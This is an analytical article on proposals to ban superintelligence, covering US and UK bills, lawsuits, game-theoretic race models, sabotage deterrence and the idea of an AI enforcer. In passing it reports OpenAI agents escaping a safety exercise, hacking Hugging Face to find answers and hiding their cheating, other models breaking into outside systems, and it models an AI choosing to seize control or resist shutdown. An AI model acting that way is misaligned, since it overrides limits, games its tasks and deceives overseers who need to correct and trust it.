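Estimates of how well a ban would work mostly assume that humans do the research, which is becoming outdated. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the figure is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But even a much smaller share would matter to inspectors, because most of their methods for finding secret projects rely on human staff, who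 might inform on colleagues, need salaries and can be offered asylum.

An AI that does research is also easy to copy. Barnett's 2026 paper notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better methods have also cut the cost of running an open model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting improvements in chips. The smallest cluster that could run a team of AI researchers would therefore keep shrinking.

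Automating research would help enforcers in one way, because people would object less to constant monitoring of an AI than of a scientist. A classifier could read everything that models write on declared chips and block forbidden research. Companies already use such filters against other kinds of misuse. However, users can disguise their requests, and the filter would not cover a stolen model running on undeclared chips.

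It is less clear how much automated researchers could achieve without many chips. If the benefits of the best ideas appear only in large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, then a million of them with 16 chips would soon run out of ways to test their ideas. But half of Barnett's 36 innovations needed little computing power, which suggests that such researchers could still make progress. Epoch AI considers the net effect uncertain and adds that automated researchers might find ways around the compute bottleneck. Chip limits would help in either case, but nobody can say by how much.

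Scher's first choice is to prevent the development of models that can do this work. An agreement might, for instance, limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. These rules would probably rule out any useful new coding agent, even one meant only for building websites. As with other capability tests, a low score also wouldn't prove that a model lacked the ability.

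Such a rule would come too late for models that already exist. Barnett's 2026 plan would let people keep running existing AI because it isn't yet catastrophically dangerous, but the plan's definition of that danger includes any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one. If current models meet that definition, or the next ones do before a treaty takes effect, governments would have to control how people run models as well as which ones they train. Deleting the models would not reassure rival countries, because the largest open ones take up only about a terabyte, and no country could prove that it had kept no copy.

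## What have campaigners and lawmakers proposed to prohibit?

No government has adopted any of the draft treaties, which set detailed limits on chips, training and research. The proposals with political support are much simpler, and the best known is a single sentence of about thirty words.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to today's AI models, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.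 The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

Scientific consensus is a weaker standard than proof, but the statement also requires public buy-in. The original rule would have let anyone who proved a superintelligence friendly build it, whereas under the statement the public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe, for reasons such as not wanting it to take their jobs. The signatories didn't specify how to measure buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and a legislative vote might give different answers.

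The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, so it can't show which the public prefers. Respondents could also give that answer without deciding what would count as proof, or whether to keep the ban if another country ignored it.

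Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The criticism is fair, because the statement doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would enforce a ban. Its organisers could reply that they wanted to show how many people shared the goal, and that legislators could work out the details.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to restrict something easier to define, the construction of new data centres. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The findings in the *AI Data Center Moratorium* text from Sanders's office quote the 2025 statement. An inspector can easily recognise a building site, but companies could still train any AI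 they liked in existing data centres.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed banning superintelligence itself. They announced the bill on 3 September. MeriTalk says they introduced it that day, but a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), noted that the full text wasn't out yet. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their release of that date, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

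The bill followed a summer of security failures. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating, Axios reported. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, argued that governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot.

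The bill would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines more broadly than most researchers do. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the term covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

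A separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. This threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI agreement, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about three days. Like any fixed limit on training, it would also become less effective as better methods let developers build equally capable systems with fewer operations.

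The condition for ending the pause is administrative, so a president who disliked the law would only prolong the pause by refusing to staff the department.

The department would be a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The bill's sponsors don't explain how officials would do this, though the department would have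 to find the system very early because, by the sponsors' definition, it might be able to overthrow the government.

A court could dissolve a company that violated the ban, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) contrasts these penalties with the European Union's AI Act, which relies on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

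Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by people outside companies. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would have to show that an executive knew the system might be illegal. This protects people who were unaware of the risk from prison, but it also gives executives a reason not to test thoroughly for dangerous abilities, unless the department does its own testing.

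The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement.

### A ban that no proof can lift

The ban on superintelligence is permanent, with no exception for a system that someone has proved safe. In this respect it is stricter than both the 2025 statement and the original rule. Only Congress could repeal it, and Congress could do so for any reason, such as worry about China, without proof that superintelligence is safe.

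A conditional ban also gives a company that wants to build superintelligence a reason to pay for the research that would satisfy the condition, whereas under a permanent ban the company would do better to hire lobbyists to fight it.

Casar may not think an exemption is necessary. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI that has gone beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". Under that definition, a system that people could reliably control would not be a superintelligence and would need no exemption. But the bill also covers any system that outperforms humans in most domains, even if people can reliably control it.

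### Would it ban today's models?

The sponsors changed their definition between the announcement and the introduction. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is noticeably broader than the release of 23 September:

| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
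| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Covered | Not mentioned |

The early wording is almost the standard definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a company that announced it had built AGI would have come close to admitting a crime. OpenAI's president suggested that people might date AGI to about GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale when he said this. The early definition would probably have covered the leading models, because they can match people at mathematics, programming and many other kinds of intellectual work.

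The later wording is harder to apply. Ganglani argued in October that no model on the market came close to meeting it, because the best language models still fail tasks that a competent intern can handle. But a system can fail some of those tasks and still outperform people in most domains. Since then, Claude has also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably beyond any intern.

Whether the earlier definition covers today's models depends on which humans a court compares them with. A prosecutor could already make a good case that they outperform a typical adult in academic and professional subjects. If the court chose the best specialist in each field instead, a company could point to models' uneven judgement and their trouble working out what users want. The later definition probably doesn't cover today's models, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when the penalty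 is dissolution.

The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* answers complaints about vagueness by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation. He adds that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. Both points are reasonable, but vague rules are usually enforced through fines or licences, and courts expect more precision from a law that can send people to prison.

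Another part of the bill, which deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", is more likely to affect existing models. Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. OpenAI's agents had already tried to deceive the people supervising them. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so regulators would have to decide whether "deceive" means producing a falsehood on request or misleading people for the system's own ends.

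Self-modification raises a similar problem. Ganglani notes that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, and that software that automatically adjusts a training run's settings is a weak form of it. Casar told reporters that the bill targets models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "Without human input" would exempt most of today's research, because people still supervise the AI. But a company could perhaps keep the exemption by having an employee click "approve".

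Ganglani also thinks the bill might cover a narrow model that could design a pathogen but do little else. As Stan reads the text, such a model wouldn't be a superintelligence, because it couldn't destroy humanity by itself. But it would clearly have a precursor characteristic. The precursor rules could therefore matter more than the ban, since they could apply to machines that already exist.

### The British bill

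Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators were also seeking a ban. Alex Sobel, a Member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in September 2026.

The bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also require monitoring and restricting precursors (resources or inputs that could contribute materially to building superintelligence), and would promote an international prohibition.

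This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether a system is smarter than a person. A court would consider what the system could do to the police, the armed forces or a regulator. That is closer to what people fear, and to Casar's description of his own bill. But whether a system is banned would depend on how well the authorities defend themselves. A hacking system that could shut down a poorly protected ministry might be illegal until the ministry fixed its software, and then become legal without having changed.

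Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an ordinary member rather than the government. Few such bills become law unless the government gives them time and support.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, agrees with part of the Sobel bill's purpose. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. The bill is therefore unlikely to pass soon.

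The G20 may also be an awkward place to start. In early September, all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast.

### Asking a judge instead

Campaigners have also sought a halt without new legislation. On 12 November Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

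Those warnings make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but the plaintiffs face other obstacles. California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and no superintelligence has yet caused such a loss. The state's supreme court has allowed an organisation to count the resources it diverted to fighting a practice, which may help. A judge may also think that Congress should decide the future of a whole industry. Even if the plaintiffs win, an injunction would bind only the companies they sued, so competitors could carry on.

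Two months earlier, some chatbot subscribers had sued for nearly the opposite reason. They claimed that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

### What the companies and the president want

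Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have called for more government oversight, which puts them at odds with President Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Amodei has also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss safety, but Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

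Oversight is much less restrictive than a ban. In November OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Sanders's office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

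Some of their employees go further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course. Their support deserves some weight because they have seen the work from the inside and could lose their jobs under a ban, but we can't tell from a few signatures what most of their colleagues think.

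Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would slow medicine and science and keep prices high. Casar replied that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence hesitated to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

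Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He probably wasn't using the word as these bills do, because in the same speech he renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. His opposition to strict rules is clearer. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the United States well ahead of China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

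### Could any of this become law?

The American bill, which Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and was still in committee in November. The same article reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Sanders and Casar had said that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, has since repeated the demand for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban.

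The bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, which would require many Republicans. The issue crosses party lines, and Sanders and Bannon attended the same conference on it in September. But agreeing that AI is dangerous is easier than agreeing to create a new federal department, and a full ban is very unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

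Voters have shown more interest in data centres. In the midterms, communities voted on about 45 data centre measures and passed around 33 restrictive ones. Landes warns against reading this as support for a ban, because people were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

Ganglani expects the bill to fail as written but to make milder rules look like a reasonable compromise. Several milder proposals already exist. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up other AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

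| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the ban | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Data-centre moratorium | Building new AI data centres | A law protecting the public from AI's dangers | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Repeal | Congress |
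| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The new department |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Developing, deploying or operating AI that could overpower the British authorities | Repeal | Parliament |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Further development of the most advanced models by the companies sued | A later court order | A judge |

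## Would a ban last?

If one of these bills passed, how long the ban lasted would depend on the governments able to build superintelligence. Each would have to keep deciding whether to obey the ban while guessing what its rivals were doing. Game theory can help show when obeying is the better choice.

### Two states and one prize

Suppose that two states can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. Winning a race is worth 4 and losing it is worth 1, and if both race, each wins half the time and gets 2.5 on average. But with probability p, the winner loses control of its superintelligence and both states get 0. The numbers are invented. One state's average payoffs are:

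| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 × (1 − p) |
| Race | 4 × (1 − p) | 2.5 × (1 − p) |

If superintelligence is perfectly safe, p is 0 and a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2.5, although each would get 3 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call a race inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

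The game changes once the danger, p, is above 25%. Racing alone is then worth less than 3, so neither state gains by breaking a ban that the other is keeping. This makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. But if one state races, the other still does better by racing too, so a race is also an equilibrium. As *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains, this kind of game is called a stag hunt. Two hunters would both prefer to catch a stag together, but each would rather catch a rabbit alone than wait for a partner who never comes.

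In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The p needed for restraint rises with the prize. If winning is worth 10 instead of 4, p has to reach 70%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. With the payoffs in the table, a government that took this as its p would get 3.6 from racing while its rival held back, so fear would not be enough to stop it from racing.

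Danger also does little to stop a race that has already begun. When the rival is racing, the expected payoff is 2.5 × (1 − p) for racing and 1 × (1 − p) for holding back. The danger, p, shrinks both by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this "cancellation effect" from a more elaborate model and concludes that accidents short of total disaster will not slow the race either.

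The cancellation assumes that the danger, p, is the same whether one state races or two. If competition makes both states careless, joining the race may be worse than losing it. For example, if p is 50% with one state racing and 85% with two, the second state gets 0.5 by holding back and 0.375 by racing.

Tan suggests making the winner share the prize. If winning were worth 3 and losing 2, a state could never gain by breaking a ban that its rival was keeping. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it had superintelligence, when nobody may be able to force it to.

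Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that winning the race is worth less than it seems, because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. In their revised payoffs, a state gets 3 if it races alone or if both states hold back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never leaves a state worse off than holding back, and a nervous government would probably still choose it. They reply that no government is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

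### Catching a cheat in time

Detection can hold a ban together when fear can't. Keep p at 10%, and suppose that the rival notices a cheat in time with probability d and joins the race. Cheating is then worth 3.6 if it goes unnoticed and 2.25 if it doesn't, or on average

3.6 − 1.35d,

which is less than 3 when d is above 44%. So inspectors needn't be perfect. With a prize of 10, however, even an open race is worth 4.95 to each side, and no rate of detection is enough unless the response also stops the project or punishes the cheat.

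The speed of detection matters as well. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why that is so hard to arrange. In its model, two developers who would both like to stop may race forever if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, because a developer that stops falls behind while the danger continues. If they learn quickly enough, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, though somewhat late, since each would prefer the other to stop first.

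The outcome also depends on trust. If each developer thinks its rival is quite likely to be the sort that never stops, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race endlessly. In that middle range, slightly faster detection can do harm, because it makes it more attractive to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. Much faster detection removes this harm.

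A ban that is stable at first may become less so. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a pause during which two countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, which has stopped development. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have more computing power. That leaves less time to respond to cheating, so more monitoring is needed to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months.

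Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that the agreement never works at all. The decimals come from invented inputs and deserve no weight, but the reasoning is sound. It is also an argument for limiting the production of chips as well as their use, since a pause in which the stock of chips stopped growing would keep the response time from shrinking for this reason. (Falling computing requirements would still shrink it.)

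### Six months' grace

Gan's model also helps check the estimate by Scher and colleagues that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, which roughly fits the estimate. But public models are an imperfect guide because companies may not release their strongest systems.

A follower six months behind may also take more or less than six months to catch up. It learns from the leader's publications and products, and has less left to learn from them as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would take a year to catch up, in line with a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would take only 4.4 months. Six months is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but catching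 up could easily take twice as long. Building superintelligence would take longer than matching today's American models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer.

### If the race resumes

If a ban broke down, the danger would depend partly on how many teams were ready to race and what they knew about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

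Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place gains it e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the benefit is εse/µ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.
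3. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
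|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of the teams' abilities generally make the race more dangerous. But adding teams can reduce the danger when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the danger falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

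The number of teams is something a ban can affect. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If a ban closed most of those and then collapsed between two governments, the race would have fewer entrants than it would have had without a ban. (Enmity might well be higher after a broken treaty.)

The result about knowledge counts against inspections, because inspectors would tell each side how advanced the other is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks with safety if they learn that they are close. The United States and China are fairly close. Still, inspection is mainly meant to prevent a race from resuming, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that a race is already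 under way.

### Why it might fail anyway

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM network, thought every attempt to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist seemed doomed. Once somebody posts a practical recipe for self-improving AI that can be given any goal, he argued, many people will give it many different goals, some of which conflict with human ones. He expected competition for physical resources to decide which AIs survive, and the survivors to define in hindsight what is moral.

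Schmidhuber's argument is strong against trying to control superintelligence after the method for building it is public. It is much weaker against an earlier ban, which would aim to stop anyone from discovering that method. Developers also need hardware as well as a method. Much of what they need to know to train a large language model is already public, but few organisations can afford the chips to train a leading one. The argument would be strong again if a superintelligence could improve itself on hardware that many people own.

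A related worry is that almost complete compliance isn't enough. MIRI concedes that a single reckless project outside its proposed agreement could cancel out everyone else's sacrifice. Suppose that each of the 72 programmes has a 99.9% chance of complying in any given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one breaks the ban is

1 − 0.999^72 ≈ 7%

in one year and 51% in ten. But breaking a ban is not the same as building a superintelligence. If only one violator in a hundred could finish before somebody stopped it, the ten-year risk would be 0.7%. The compliance rate therefore matters less than what the violators are able to do, which is why most plans concentrate on chips.

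States are the most capable of violating a ban. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, part of the precedent that Joy admired, and then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned how large it was only when insiders defected. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI did most of the work.

A state can also leave openly. Under the MIRI agreement, a country that withdraws has to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and other members may still act against it afterwards if it races to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to help neutralise its own clusters, so this requirement depends on the threat of action by other members.

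Critics add that a ban some people can evade makes things worse by holding back only the careful ones. MIRI agrees that this could happen if too few countries join. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there could undercut law-abiding competitors and lobby their own governments to stay out. MIRI proposes banning imports of these companies' AI services and offering members the use of shared computing clusters. It would also apply the research ban to citizens abroad, so a scientist who moved to evade it would risk arrest.

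A ban that might fail can still be worth having. Suppose that an unrestricted race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, that a ban carries none while it holds, and that a failed ban carries 50% because reckless developers are then in the lead. The ban reduces the total risk if its chance of failing is below 60% (30 ÷ 50). People who oppose a ban because they expect it to fail need to show either that failure is very likely or that it would make the race far more dangerous.

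Advocates of a ban reply that large projects are hard to hide, that criminal law deters most people, and that even a temporary delay is useful.

The value of delay depends on how people use it. Gan set up the model so that a year's pause for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but these figures are targets from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not measurements. In the same model, a pause can also make AI advance faster afterward. If computing power doubles every six months during a two-year pause, it grows to 16 times its starting level. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so AI would then advance four times as fast as before. The pause would add time before the most dangerous period but make that period shorter. A temporary ban therefore needs either a limit on the stock of chips or a plan for restarting slowly.

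### Deterrence by sabotage

States might deter one another from building superintelligence even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce a superintelligence capable of dominating other states. They argued that states would expect this sabotage and so would not try to build one. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

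MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state using it would threaten to wreck a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that leading projects are vulnerable to all of these because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, their security is lax, and their supply chains are fragile.

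*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. It also notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it.

Progress toward superintelligence is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because its developers relied on better methods rather than more chips. A state that misses such an advance may act too late, and one that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project may start a war by accident. Each side may also attack early because it expects the other to.

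The proposed red line is thousands of AIs carrying out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes dangerously late and is easy to approach in small steps. The objection has become stronger as companies gradually hand over more of their research to AI, since there may be no particular day on which a rival could say they had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation.

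MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state that gives up its project loses it for certain, so it may as well continue and see whether the saboteurs succeed. If success is worth a hundred times the cost of trying, an attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 99% of the time.

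Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a state that continued anyway would reveal its intentions and face harsher measures. That is true, but those measures would amount to a threat of wider war, which is more frightening than a threat against AI projects but less believable between nuclear powers. Bombing data centres also doesn't stop progress in algorithms, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such deterrence to slow AI temporarily, not halt it permanently.

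MIRI would move the red line back to chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see and attack. Deterrence would then resemble the draft treaties, with sabotage as the penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route towards inspections that both sides accept, and the threat of sabotage is probably more useful for that than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

Others at RAND would rather make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. In the two-state game, resilience raises the payoff for losing. A government that expected to survive a rival's success would have more time to check a suspicion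 before acting on it. But resilience is no help against an uncontrolled superintelligence powerful enough to kill everyone.

### Would an AI enforcer last?

An AI that enforced the ban alone would avoid most of these problems, because it would have no partner to distrust. But nobody would watch it as closely as two rival governments watch each other, so the ban would last only as long as the AI kept its goals, stayed ahead and was still willing to give up power when the time came.

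An AI that wants to protect people will resist losing that goal, because it will expect them to be less safe if it stops wanting to protect them. But its goals could still change through errors in its learning or through tampering. Its understanding of a goal could also drift while the wording stayed the same. For example, Goertzel's AI Nanny must not do anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. If, a century from now, some people had copied themselves into computers a thousand times over, the Nanny would have to decide whether to count each copy as a human. Whatever it decided, it would not see the decision as a change to its goals.

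An enforcer that may not improve quickly has a harder time staying ahead, because people's tools keep getting better. If it controlled the chip factories, it could slow their progress by limiting the world's supply of chips.

Handing over power is the least certain part. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models relations between people and a powerful AI as another game with a peaceful and a hostile equilibrium. The AI can cooperate or seize control, and people can trust it or try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by seizing control, it prefers to cooperate with people who trust it.

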